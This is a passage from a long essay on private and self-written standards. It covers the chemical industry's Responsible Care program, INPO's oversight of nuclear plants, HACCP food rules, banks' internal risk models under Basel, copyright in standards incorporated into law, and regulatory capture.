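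The market has hardly changed since the act. In 2012 the three firms accounted for 96 percent of all ratings from SEC-registered agencies, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *S&P, Moody's and Fitch Dominate Ratings Market* (2012). In 2024 the Congressional Research Service reported that they had issued about 95 percent of outstanding ratings and earned 91 percent of revenue, although ten agencies were registered. Egan-Jones, a small competitor, cites SEC staff figures showing that S&P had 50 percent and Moody's 31.7 percent of 2.11 million ratings.

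These shares probably understate recent changes, because a count of outstanding ratings includes many that the large agencies issued years ago. But if federal references had been the three firms' main support, the firms should have lost more than a percentage point in twelve years once the references were removed. The small change fits Flandreau and Sławatyniec's view that reliance on ratings does not depend on any one rule. It is also compatible with White's argument, since decades of protection gave the three firms reputations that investors still relied on after the federal references disappeared.

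## Rules that firms write for themselves, with and without enforcement

Moody's, Visa and Underwriters Laboratories wrote standards for other firms to meet, but a firm can also write rules for itself. Such a rule becomes binding only when someone else can penalize the firm heavily for abandoning it. If a supermarket decides that its staff will check the floors for spills every hour, no outsider has to accept the rule, and the manager can relax or drop it without asking anyone.

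### A chemical industry code without sanctions

Members of a trade association sometimes write a rule together and promise each other to follow it. After a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the public blamed the whole chemical industry. The share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. The policy researcher Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes on their members only in industries that the public and government distrust.

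In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted a program called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. The program had ten guiding principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes listed what companies should manage but set no performance targets. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying by how much, so a company could arguably comply by using less office paper.

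Members graded their own progress each year and sent the association the result, signed by the chief executive. No outsider had to check it. The association could revoke a company's membership, but it had not expelled anyone for breaking the codes. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." Antitrust law also limits how far competitors can go in punishing one another.

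King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the program reduced pollution. They used a federal inventory in which factories report their toxic emissions, and followed 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Comparing raw emissions would have been unfair to large plants and to those making dirtier products, so they built a relative measure:

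1. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol.
2. For each branch of the industry and each year, they estimated how much a plant with a given number of employees would normally emit.
3. They scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.
4. They averaged the scores of each firm's plants, giving larger plants more weight, and compared how members' and nonmembers' scores changed from year to year.

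The sample included 130 firms that belonged to the program in 1990. They were larger than average and polluted more than other firms of similar size in the same branch. Toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade, but members improved more slowly than nonmembers. Members kept reducing emissions at about the same pace as before the program, while the rest of the industry sped up its reductions.

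The evidence that the program slowed its members' improvement is weaker than the evidence that it failed to speed it up. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself, to remove lasting differences between firms, members' slower improvement was no longer statistically significant. That test could draw only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. But none of the tests showed members improving faster than nonmembers.

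King and Lenox think dirty firms used the program to hide their poor performance, since outsiders could not easily tell careless members from careful ones. The trade association replied that it had since replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security program with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

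Responsible Care was not binding in the period that King and Lenox studied. More than 1,300 chemical firms sold chemicals without belonging to the association. A company that left would have lost its seat at the association's meetings but kept its customers and permits.

### Nuclear operators, their insurers and their regulator

The nuclear industry also had an accident that damaged every company's reputation, at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. The presidential commission that investigated it concluded that meeting federal rules was not enough, and that the industry should "set and police its own standards of excellence." The utilities responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

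INPO has no legal authority. The congressional auditor, GAO, reported in *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) that INPO set objectives for its members without telling them how to meet them, and relied on peer pressure. Its teams evaluated each plant about every 17 months. The American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026) describes how INPO also monitors data between visits, from the performance of single components to a plant's monthly power output. INPO writes up any large enough gap as an area for improvement.

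On paper, this is only somewhat stricter than Responsible Care. The main difference is that a utility that ignored INPO could face action from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors. The political scientist Joseph Rees, who wrote a book about INPO, called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet." NRC inspectors stationed at the plants had to read INPO's reports and make sure the utility had told the NRC about every significant safety problem in them. King and Lenox note that INPO itself had twice passed its findings to the NRC, and that in one of those cases the NRC ordered a shutdown.

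Insurance gave utilities another reason to cooperate. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, reactor owners share the cost of a large accident at any one plant, so each has a financial interest in how the others run theirs. The nuclear engineer and blogger Jack Devanney thinks a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. That may be an overstatement, but insurers consult INPO's practices when they decide whether to cover a reactor and what to charge, according to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026).

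In Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), industry leaders credit INPO's success to the personal involvement of chief executives and to harsh but private peer reviews, not to penalties. According to the article, US reactors ran about 60 percent of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90 percent of the time by the late 2000s. But running time mainly measures reliability, and owners had an obvious financial reason to raise it.

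King and Lenox could compare members of Responsible Care with companies outside it. Nobody can do the same for INPO, because every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from peer review and how much from the regulator and insurers. INPO also had far fewer members to watch, and utilities competed less with one another than chemical companies did, so they lost less by sharing what they knew. The Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation* reports that the commission investigating the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill asked whether oil companies could create a similar body to supplement government oversight. Oil companies bid against one another for drilling rights, which would probably make sharing harder.

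New reactor companies may soon provide some of the missing evidence. Camacho reported in April 2026 that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot program for advanced reactors had joined INPO's program for suppliers. An adviser to Aalo Atomics, one of the nine, said it was "too early" to commit to INPO's framework before the NRC had decided how it would oversee small commercial reactors. Most of these companies have never built a reactor, so they have no operating plant to insure and nothing for their peers to inspect. Their hesitation suggests that concern for the industry's reputation is not enough on its own to make companies join.

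The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) plans to inspect existing plants less often, and its chair has defended the plan partly by citing the industry's strong safety culture. If utilities follow the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) partly because they fear the NRC, fewer inspections could weaken that culture.

INPO keeps its reports from the public, which probably makes utilities more candid but can also leave the public unaware of safety problems. GAO found about 12 cases over two years in which the NRC had decided not to issue a public notice about a safety problem because INPO had already warned the industry.

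### Laws that require a firm to write its own plan

Bhopal also led Congress to pass a law telling OSHA to write rules on chemical accidents. In 1992 the agency required any firm that handled large quantities of certain dangerous chemicals to analyze what could go wrong, write procedures to prevent it and follow them. OSHA did not say what the procedures had to be.

This is management-based regulation, meaning law that requires a firm to write its own risk plan and follow it, instead of prescribing the measures. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, distinguish it from two more familiar kinds of rule by the stage of production at which the government steps in. For a plant that makes cooked chicken, the three might look like this:

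| Kind of rule | Stage | What the government might require |
|---|---|---|
| Technology-based | Production | Use this model of oven for this many minutes |
| Performance-based | Result | No more than a set amount of bacteria in the finished meat |
| Management-based | Planning | Find out where bacteria could survive, choose controls and keep records |

Coglianese and Lazer argue that the management-based approach makes most sense when firms differ too much for one technology to suit them all and the government cannot easily measure the result. Chemical accidents fit both conditions, since plants vary widely and most have no accident in a given year. Several recent AI safety laws take the same approach.

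The approach uses the firm's knowledge of its own operations, but a manager has a reason to leave a known hazard out of the plan if it would be expensive to fix and an inspector would never notice it. Regulators can respond by approving plans in advance, as Canada does for fish processors, or by checking them during inspections, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does. Advance approval catches weak plans sooner but takes far more staff.

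### How Pillsbury's method became food law

The flour company Pillsbury developed the best-known method of this kind in the 1960s, when it was making food for astronauts with NASA and the US Army. Testing the finished food could not ensure it was safe, because each test destroyed the package and so only a sample could be tested. If one package in 1,000 is contaminated, a company that tests 300 of them still has about a 74 percent chance of finding nothing wrong. So Pillsbury concentrated on controlling production. It presented the method, now known as Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP), at a national food safety conference in 1971.

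A maker of cooked hamburger patties would apply it roughly as follows:

1. Draw a flow chart of production and list the hazards at each stage, such as bacteria in the raw beef.
2. Find the critical control points, where the plant can remove a hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level. Cooking is one.
3. Set a limit for each point, such as an internal temperature of 155°F.
4. Decide how and how often to check that limit.
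5. Decide in advance what to do when a batch misses it, including how to keep that batch off the market.
6. Keep records and check regularly that the whole plan works.

Pillsbury could have dropped its food-safety method, HACCP, at any time. The method became law in stages, usually after people fell ill. In 1973, after botulism in canned soup killed a man, the FDA wrote similar principles into its rules for canned food. In 1993, undercooked hamburgers from the restaurant chain Jack in the Box killed four children. The FDA issued a HACCP rule for seafood in 1995, and the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) issued one for meat and poultry in 1996. A meat plant cannot legally sell its products without USDA inspection, so a plant that refused to write a HACCP plan could lose its business.

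The FDA also publishes a detailed guide to acceptable seafood plans. The guide is optional, but a processor that departs from it must show scientifically that its own measures are adequate. Coglianese and Lazer warn that firms may come to treat such guides as compulsory and lose the flexibility the law was supposed to give them.

Many firms wrote poor plans. The USDA reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth in 2000 and 2001 and found significant violations in 44, nearly always because the plant had not fully analyzed its hazards. USDA inspectors were present at every plant, but they were qualified to judge only whether a plant was following its plan, not whether the plan was adequate. Officials in the two largest inspection offices said that reviewing all the plans in their areas could take up to five more years. The FDA visited fish processors only once a year, and three years after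 its rule took effect, most processors still had plans that did not comply.

Contamination still fell after the 1996 rule. The USDA found Salmonella about 10 to 60 percent less often than before, depending on the product. Illnesses from seven kinds of bacteria that the government tracks fell by 23 percent between 1996 and 2001. These comparisons don't include a group of similar plants without plans, so other changes could explain part of the drop.

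The Salmonella figures are also hard to interpret because the 1996 rule limited how often the bacteria could turn up in samples of raw meat, and plants may have been responding to that performance standard. In 2001 a federal appeals court ruled that the USDA could not close a plant for failing the Salmonella test, partly because the meat might already have been contaminated when it arrived.

Evidence from other industries is also mixed. Massachusetts required firms to plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals, and emissions there fell faster than the national average, but so did emissions in many nearby states without such a law. Coglianese and Nash conclude in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that these methods can help but are not reliable enough to be the main means of environmental protection.

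### Banks that measure their own risk

Financial regulators have let banks use their own calculations to determine how much capital they need. In October 1994, JPMorgan published for free RiskMetrics, a simplified version of its method for estimating how much it could lose on its investments, along with the data needed to run it. The method estimates value at risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small, stated share of days.

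The main input is volatility, or how much the portfolio's value typically moves in a day. RiskMetrics gave recent days more weight. It updated its estimate of squared volatility by adding 94 percent of the previous day's estimate to 6 percent of the square of the latest return. If the volatility estimate was 1 percent and the portfolio then moved 3 percent in a day, the new estimate was about 1.2 percent.

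In 1996 the Basel Committee, a group of bank regulators from the largest economies, agreed to let banks use their own models to set the capital they held against trading losses. A bank did not have to use RiskMetrics, but its supervisor had to approve its model. The committee also fixed several parts of the calculation. A bank had to estimate the ten-day loss it would exceed only 1 percent of the time and multiply that loss by at least three in case the model was wrong.

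If returns follow the usual bell curve, 1 percent of days bring a loss of more than 2.33 times the volatility. Over ten independent days, volatility grows by the square root of ten, about 3.16. For a $100 million portfolio, the calculation runs as follows:

| | Volatility of 1% a day | Volatility of 0.8% a day |
|---|---|---|
| Loss exceeded on 1 day in 100 | $2.33 million | $1.86 million |
| Same loss over ten days | $7.37 million | $5.89 million |
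| Capital required, at three times that loss | $22.1 million | $17.7 million |

A bank that estimates volatility a fifth too low therefore needs a fifth less capital and saves $4.4 million. (Actual requirements also used an average over recent days, which the table leaves out.)

The committee anticipated this and had supervisors compare each bank's daily estimates with its results over about 250 trading days. With an accurate model, losses should exceed the estimate on two or three of those days. If true volatility is 1 percent but the bank reports 0.8 percent, losses will exceed the estimate on about eight days. That would normally raise the multiplier from 3 to 3.75 and bring the capital requirement back to $22.1 million, so the bank would on average gain nothing from the error.

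Supervisors have no comparable check on loans. From 2007, the Basel II rules let banks with approved models estimate each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year, and the estimate helped determine how much capital the loan required. Loan defaults, like bond defaults, are rare. If 1,000 borrowers each have a 0.38 percent chance of default, about four will default in a year. A bank that understates that chance by a quarter predicts about three, and supervisors cannot tell from one year's results which estimate was right.

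Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used German loan records from 2008 to 2012 to see what banks did with this freedom. Of the 1,603 banks in their sample, 45, mostly the largest, had adopted the models. Supervisors approved the models for one group of loans at a time, so for several years a bank's capital requirement depended on its own estimates for some loans but not for others. Many companies also borrowed from more than one of these banks, so Behn and colleagues could compare two banks' estimates of the same company's risk in the same year when only one of the banks would save capital by reporting a low figure.

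The banks' estimates of default risk were 22 to 29 percent lower when they affected required capital than when they did not. For a typical borrower, this cut required capital by 12.5 to 17.5 percent. The banks put the average chance of default on loans under the new rules at 1.8 percent, but between 2.1 and 3.0 percent of these loans defaulted each year. If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital, an increase of 76 percent.

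Banks charged an average of 8.8 percent on the loans they reported as safer and 7.9 percent on the others, which suggests that they were not simply too optimistic. The gap between estimated and actual defaults was also wider at banks that were short of capital, which had the most to gain from low estimates.

The problem was worse among loans made after the rules took effect, so the rules seem to have changed which loans banks made and how well the models worked on them. This does not mean that employees were altering figures to deceive supervisors, since a bank's estimate for a loan did not suddenly fall when the loan moved to the new rules. Behn and colleagues compare the problem to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. They do not claim to have weighed all the costs and benefits. The older system had drawbacks too, because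 it charged the same for safe and risky companies, and banks that adopted the models increased their lending by about 9 percent relative to the others.

The German results are the strongest evidence here that legal force does not make a self-written rule accurate. Banks had to use the models once they had adopted them, and supervisors had examined every model. But each bank knew far more about its borrowers than the supervisor did, and it saved money when its estimates were low.

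### When a court holds a firm to its own rule

Courts can also give force to private rules, though less predictably than regulators. King and Lenox suggest that a chemical company sued over pollution could use its membership in Responsible Care to argue that it had followed accepted practice. That would count as evidence but would not settle the case. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the court held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios even though carrying them was not standard practice in the industry.

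In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper*, each towing three coal barges north along the Atlantic coast, passed a sheltered anchorage in Delaware in fair weather. A gale rose the next day, and each tug lost a barge. Four other tows had taken shelter after a morning forecast, and the evening forecast was worse. The masters of the *Montrose* and *Hooper* did not hear the evening forecast because their radios were not working. The radios belonged to the masters, and the tugs' owner had neither supplied nor maintained them.

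*The T.J. Hooper* is famous for the idea that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt new devices, but Judge Hand also found that the tug industry had no general custom on radios to defer to. One company supplied its tugs with radios, and the rest left it to their crews. Hand reasoned that when some firms have thought a device necessary, a court can say that they were right and the others too slack. One careful firm's practice can therefore become evidence against its competitors, even though they never agreed to it.

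A firm's own written policy may promise more than the law requires. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), a customer sued after slipping on a puddle in a store's garden section. The trial judge told the jury that it could treat Wal-Mart's employee manual as evidence of what the company considered ordinary care. The customer won, but Indiana's Supreme Court ordered a new trial. The court held that the legal test is what a reasonable person would do, and that a company may choose to be more careful than that.

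American courts often allow a jury to hear that a firm broke its own rule, but the breach does not prove negligence by itself. A supermarket that requires hourly floor checks and misses one may have to explain the missed check to a jury. It can still win if a reasonable store would have checked only every two hours.

Publishing the policy adds another risk, because customers may rely on it. In 1998 the Federal Trade Commission accused the web company GeoCities of misleading users about what it did with their personal information, although no general federal law required websites to have a privacy policy. GeoCities settled. The complaint depended on whether the company's promises were true, not on how much privacy they offered. A firm can usually avoid such a charge by changing its policy before it changes its conduct, or by promising nothing specific.

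Lawyers therefore have reason to advise a firm to keep its rules vague and its internal findings off paper, but management-based regulation depends on specific rules and written findings. Coglianese and Lazer note this problem with environmental audits, in which a company looks for and records its own violations. US authorities have tried to reassure companies that they will generally not use those records against them.

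## What makes a private standard legitimate

Legitimacy means acceptance that a rule-maker is entitled to set a rule. A firm can follow a rule without that acceptance, out of fear or convenience. The restaurant Cisero's accepted the card companies' terms because it could not survive without cards, then fought in court over their power to fine it. The rules bound the restaurant, but its owners did not see them as legitimate.

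Compliance is poor evidence that a standard is legitimate, because a firm that would lose its customers by refusing will comply whether or not the standard is legitimate. Popularity is not much better evidence, since millions of people send PDF files without any opinion about who should control the format. Effectiveness is also distinct from legitimacy, since a rule against bad wiring prevents fires no matter who wrote it.

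One clue to a standard's legitimacy is what firms dispute when a decision goes against them. A manufacturer whose switch failed at Underwriters Laboratories (UL) usually fixed the switch and paid for another test. That suggests it accepted UL's right to judge, though perhaps it only wanted the label. Genesco, however, disputed Visa's right to charge it for a data breach at all.

### A fair procedure and an effective rule

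The National Fire Protection Association writes its standards through volunteer committees that hear objections and vote. Its standard for grain elevators spared operators the expense of controlling dust, and Cheit judged it generally lax. Cheit also found that such committees lacked genuine consumer representatives. Even if the procedure had been entirely fair, workers who could die in an explosion would have had much less reason than elevator operators to accept the result.

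A consensus procedure that works as designed can also produce a lax rule. In comments to the White House's budget office, UL (2012) said that consensus standards often set effective minimum requirements, and that competitors whose products perform at different levels are unlikely to agree. It said consensus had sometimes taken three to five years to reach, and decades in extreme cases.

By contrast, Visa alone imposed its ban on keeping magnetic stripe data, and merchants had no vote. Yet the ban was sensible, and by 2007 most large merchants said they obeyed it. Merchants who later went to court challenged the fines, the way the card companies calculated them and the lack of an independent hearing, but did not claim a right to keep the data. They seem to have accepted Visa's authority to write the rule but not to judge violations of it.

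### Where legitimacy comes from

In *Managing Legitimacy* (1995), the sociologist Mark Suchman defined legitimacy as a general perception that an organization's actions are "desirable, proper, or appropriate" by a society's norms. He distinguished three kinds. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on self-interest, as when a mill owner approved of UL because its label made insurance easier to get. Moral legitimacy rests on a judgment that the organization does the right thing or acts in the right way. The Internet Engineering Task Force earns much of its standing this way, by answering objections in public. Cognitive legitimacy exists when people take an organization for granted. The Connecticut judges who thought courts would deserve ridicule for ignoring the rating manuals came close to taking the manuals for granted.

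Suchman thought taken-for-granted legitimacy was the hardest kind to obtain and the most durable. The three largest rating agencies kept nearly all of the market after the 2008 crisis, which is consistent with his view. But their market share doesn't show that anyone considers them entitled to their role, because investors whose contracts still name those agencies would have kept using them whatever they thought.

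Political scientists who study the European Union distinguish types of legitimacy by stage of governing. Fritz Scharpf, in *Governing in Europe* (1999), separated input legitimacy, which comes from the participation of the governed, from output legitimacy, which comes from rules that solve their problems. Vivien Schmidt (2013) added throughput legitimacy, which comes from the quality of the procedure in between, including its openness and accountability. She argued that good results can make up for weak participation, and strong participation for poor results, but that a good procedure makes up for neither, while a bad one can discredit both. Her argument fits both cases above fairly well. The fire association's committee work did little to make up for a lax dust rule, and Visa's handling of fines damaged its standing even though the rule behind them worked.

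Benjamin Cashore (2002) asked how a private body can have authority without getting it from a government. He studied programs such as the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies wood from well-managed forests and gives environmental, social and business members equal votes. He called this non-state market-driven governance and argued that its authority comes from buyers along the supply chain. Environmental groups pressed retailers, and in 1999 Home Depot promised to prefer certified wood, which gave forest companies a reason to get certified. Industry groups set up rival programs that competed with the Council for the same buyers' approval.

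Cashore's account describes J. C. Penney's purchase orders well. It fits card security less well because it assumes an audience that can evaluate a program and reject it, which Cisero's could not do. The account also stops applying once a government makes the standard compulsory, as cities did with the National Electrical Code.

Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli, in *The New Global Rulers* (2011), examined bodies that governments and firms treat as the obvious places to write world standards, among them ISO and the International Accounting Standards Board. They surveyed companies in the United States and Europe to find out who influences the standards. Expertise and money mattered less than they expected of a purely technical process. Influence depended on "institutional complementarity," or how well a country's own system fits the global body. ISO takes one member per country, which suits Germany,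 where a single organization speaks for industry. American standards bodies are numerous and compete with one another, so American firms often heard of proposals late. In accounting, the advantage reversed because the United States had a single strong standard-setter.

This finding weakens any claim to legitimacy that rests only on formal openness, because an invitation to take part is of little use to a firm that learns of the draft after the main choices have been made.

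### Six questions for four standards

These accounts suggest a common set of questions. The answers below describe the usual position.

| Question | RFCs | UL standards | PCI DSS | Credit ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may take part? | Anyone, because the IETF has no members | Makers, regulators and consumer advocates on balanced panels, though UL writes some interim requirements alone | Firms that pay to join may comment, but the card companies founded and govern the council | Only the agency's analysts, because a rating is the agency's own opinion |
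| Who owns the text? | The authors and a trust that lets anyone copy it | UL, which sells copies | The council, which took it over from Visa | The agency, which sells its research |
| Who can appeal? | Anyone, first to the group's chair and then to higher bodies | Participants, under national consensus rules | The merchant's bank, because the merchant has no contract with Visa | The issuer, but only to the agency that rated it |
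| Who can leave? | Anyone willing to lose connection to the rest | Few makers, since rival laboratories test against the same standards | Merchants willing to give up cards | Few issuers, since many investors want one of three agencies |
| Who can read it for free? | Everyone, online | In 2012, visitors to UL's viewing rooms; full copies usually cost money | Everyone, online, after accepting a license | Most grades are free, but full reports go to subscribers |
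| Are results published? | Not by the IETF, but outsiders can measure adoption | Passes only, because UL lists certified products and not failures | Averages only, because each merchant reports privately to its bank | Yes, because US rules make agencies publish default rates by grade |

The row on leaving is much the same for all four standards because all four are binding. The other rows matter because a firm that cannot easily abandon a bad rule has more need to appeal it.

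Credit ratings rank lowest on participation and highest on published results. An investor can look up how many bonds in each grade defaulted, but nobody can look up comparable results for merchants that passed a card security assessment. The public could see from the default record how badly the agencies had misjudged mortgage securities, yet the agencies kept their position. Publishing results therefore seems to do little by itself when customers have no alternative.

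### When the author gives up control

Some authors have handed their standards to a body that they did not wholly control.

| Standard | Use before the handover | New home | What the author kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSL | Built into Netscape's leading browser | IETF, which published it as TLS in 1999 | No special rights over the text |
| Visa's card security rules | In Visa's contracts with banks | PCI council, 2006 | A share in governing the council, and its own penalties |
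| QUIC | In Chrome and on Google's sites from 2013 | IETF, from 2015 | Its browser and websites |
| Model Context Protocol | Supported by OpenAI, Google and Microsoft | Agentic AI Foundation, 2025 | No formal veto, but an Anthropic engineer kept a lead post |

In every row, the standard was widely used before the handover. PDF also fits, since Adobe waited 14 years before submitting it to ISO. The pattern may partly reflect which cases people remember, because a company that donates a format nobody uses attracts no attention. But official, multinational governance from the start did not make firms adopt OSI.

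Transferring a standard from the firm that wrote it to a separate body can add legitimacy, mostly among competitors, such as Microsoft with TLS and Discover with PCI DSS. Merchants bound by PCI DSS gained almost nothing from the transfer, because the same card companies still set the fines. Competitors do not always need a transfer either. OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, adopted the Model Context Protocol while Anthropic still owned it.

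When a firm hands its standard to an outside body, one useful test of legitimacy is whether that body has ever overruled the firm. The IETF changed QUIC so much that Google, which had designed the protocol, had to rework Chrome. Visa gave up less when it transferred its card security rules, because it lost sole control of the text but kept the power to punish violations.

Rating agencies never handed over their methods, partly because a rating depends on judgment that can't be fully written down, but more because of their business model. Netscape, Visa, Google and Anthropic earned their money elsewhere and gained when others adopted their standards. A rating agency sells its judgment, and would have little left to sell if every competitor could produce the same rating. Ratings still became binding, so a private judgment can gain great force without its author giving up control.

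### Laws under private copyright

UL, like most standards bodies, kept the copyright in its standards when governments began to cite them. The U.S. Senate's *Pro Codes Act of 2026* (2026), a bill on such copyrights, counts more than 23,000 sections of federal regulations that incorporate private standards by reference. UL's standards appeared 187 times in 2012.

Revenue from copyrighted standards pays for some of the features that make them legitimate. UL argued that selling its standards lets a nonprofit keep participation inexpensive and stay independent of funders who want to influence the work. That argument is stronger for a body that relies mainly on sales than for UL, which also charged for testing. The opposing argument is that people must be able to read and share the laws that bind them.

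In 1997 Peter Veeck, who ran a noncommercial website about north Texas, decided to post the building codes of Anna and Savoy, two small towns there. Both had adopted a model code written by the Southern Building Code Congress International, a nonprofit with about 14,500 members. Veeck had trouble finding the towns' copies, so he bought the code from the nonprofit for $72 and posted it, although the license forbade this. The nonprofit told him to stop. A district court and a panel of appeals judges sided with the nonprofit, but the full Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled for Veeck, with six judges dissenting.

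In *Veeck v. Southern Building Code Congress International, Inc.* (2002), Judge Edith Jones gave two reasons why copyright does not protect a building code once a town enacts it as law. First, nobody can hold copyright in the law, because lawmakers act for the public and "the public are the final 'authors' of the law," whoever drafted it. Second, only one wording states the town's law accurately, so the text becomes a fact, and copyright does not protect facts.

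The court said the case would have been different if Veeck had copied the text as a model code instead of posting it as the law of Anna and Savoy. It also excluded from its ruling standards that a law merely refers to, such as a used-car price guide that New York told insurers to consult. The guide's publisher had written it for other purposes, while the building code was written only to become law. This distinction left unclear the status of standards written by UL, which had supported the nonprofit in court, because manufacturers use them whether or not a law cites them.

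Other appeals courts had disagreed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Copyright in Standards Incorporated by Reference into Law* (2025), the Second Circuit upheld the price guide's copyright in 1994, partly because ending it might be a taking of property, which the Constitution requires the government to pay for. The Ninth Circuit upheld the copyright in the American Medical Association's billing codes in 1997. The Fifth Circuit saw no taking in Veeck's case because the nonprofit had urged towns to adopt its code.

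In 2013 several standards bodies, led by the American Society for Testing and Materials (ASTM), sued Public.Resource.Org, a nonprofit that had posted thousands of standards online. The D.C. Circuit declined in 2018 to decide whether a standard loses its copyright when it becomes law. It turned instead to fair use, which allows some copying without permission, depending on the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the harm to the owner's market. The trial court then ruled that posting 184 of the 217 standards still in dispute was fair use, and the D.C. Circuit agreed in 2023. Public.Resource.Org took down 32 others.

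In 2020 the nonprofit Public.Resource.Org won a Supreme Court case over the official notes to Georgia's statutes. The majority said that "no one can own the law," but it based its decision on the fact that the legislature had, in effect, written the notes. Lower courts that have since considered the point have therefore held that standards written by private bodies keep their copyright, though the owners have mostly lost anyway because the courts found the copying to be fair use.

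The newest ruling extends this to a business. UpCodes, a startup, runs an online library of building codes, free to anyone with an account, and sells extra tools to subscribers. In 2024 it posted ten ASTM standards that Philadelphia had adopted indirectly, through a model building code that cites them. None had been free to read online before, according to Tushnet (2024), in *For-profit company can republish ASTM standards incorporated by reference into law*. On April 7, 2026, the Third Circuit refused to order UpCodes to take them down. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Am. Soc’y for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026) summarizes its reasoning on each part of the fair use test:

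- **Purpose:** ASTM writes standards to spread good practice, while UpCodes publishes them to tell people what the law is. Users pay for the tools, so the company's profits counted for little.
- **Nature of the work:** Technical standards are factual, and becoming law moved them further from what copyright mainly protects.
- **Amount:** UpCodes copied everything, but the law had adopted everything, and even the optional passages help readers interpret the rest.
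- **Market harm:** The evidence was unclear. UpCodes' copies could replace ASTM's, but ASTM had already updated nine of the ten standards, and the court did not know how much of its revenue came from standards cited in law.

The Copyright Alliance's *ASTM v. UpCodes is a Troubling Misapplication of Warhol’s Transformative Use Clarifications* objects that a copier cannot establish fair use by stating a lofty purpose. The objection has some force, because a builder who checks a wall against UpCodes' copy uses the text just as ASTM intended. But the ruling is preliminary, and the court left open whether lost sales might change the outcome.

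Nobody has yet measured well how much standards bodies lose when their codes are copied freely. The nonprofit that wrote the code Veeck posted had a budget of more than $9 million and earned perhaps 40 percent of its revenue from selling codes. If free copies had cut those sales by a quarter, it would have lost about a tenth of its income, but the court noted that the nonprofit had not tried to estimate the loss. The year after the ruling, it and two similar bodies merged into the International Code Council, which the three had founded in 1994 and which still writes building codes. The council's survival is only weak evidence that free copying does no harm, because *Veeck* bound courts in just three states.

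Congress may settle whether a standard keeps its copyright after becoming law. Two Republican and two Democratic senators reintroduced the Pro Codes Act on March 19, 2026, according to IPWatchdog's *As ‘Pro Codes Act’ is Reintroduced, Opponents Warn of Threats* (2026). Under the bill, a standard would keep its copyright if its publisher put the text online for free with a searchable table of contents and index. Publishers could require readers to open an account and would not have to allow printing or downloading. An earlier version failed to get the two-thirds majority it needed in the House in 2024.

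Standards bodies are divided over the Pro Codes Act. Pauley, who testified for the National Fire Protection Association, said it would protect the income that makes consensus standards possible. His association already lets people read its standards online for free. Delli Venneri, general counsel of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, told the same House committee that a uniform rule favors some business models over others. A body that sells training can presumably give its text away more easily than one that mostly sells documents. At the end of August, PolicyRisk's bill tracker, *Pro Codes Act of 2026* (2026), still listed the Senate bill only as introduced. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027.

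The bill also sets a test of legitimacy by defining a standards body as one that operates with openness, balance of interests, due process, an appeals process and consensus. The PCI council would probably fail this test because the card companies govern it, so the bill's guarantee would not clearly cover PCI DSS, even though Nevada has made that standard law.

Under the bill, UpCodes could still plead fair use, but its case would be weaker once anyone could read the official text for free. Jones had in mind a broader right, such as a citizen's right to quote Anna's building code in a newspaper advertisement complaining that it is too complex.

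## Three meanings of capture

A standards body can hold open meetings, balance its committees and hear appeals, and still produce a rule that favors some of the firms it governs. Capture means steering a rule or rule-maker toward the interests of some of those it governs, against its stated purpose. People use the word for at least three different problems, and evidence of one is often not evidence of another.

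| Problem | What would show it |
|---|---|
| An industry steers its regulator | The regulator's rules repeatedly depart from their purpose, to the industry's benefit, because of something the industry did |
| One firm steers a standards body | The firm's people drafted or voted through a decision that hurt a rival, and the body's normal process would probably have decided otherwise |
| A measure reshapes the field it measures | Firms design products to score well, and the products then perform worse than their scores predict |

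The last problem is not strictly capture under the definition above, because firms can adapt to a measure without influencing whoever sets it. Credit ratings are the hardest case to classify because banks may have done both.

### An industry and its regulator

The economist George Stigler gave the best-known account of capture in 1971. He argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation and benefits most from it. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture," though his article has become the standard reference for it.

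The argument depends on who has a reason to lobby. Suppose a rule that keeps out new competitors lets five firms charge ten million customers an extra $1 a year each. Each firm gains $2 million a year and would spend much of that to keep the rule, while each customer loses only $1 and won't spend time opposing it. One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a single new major airline since its creation in 1938.

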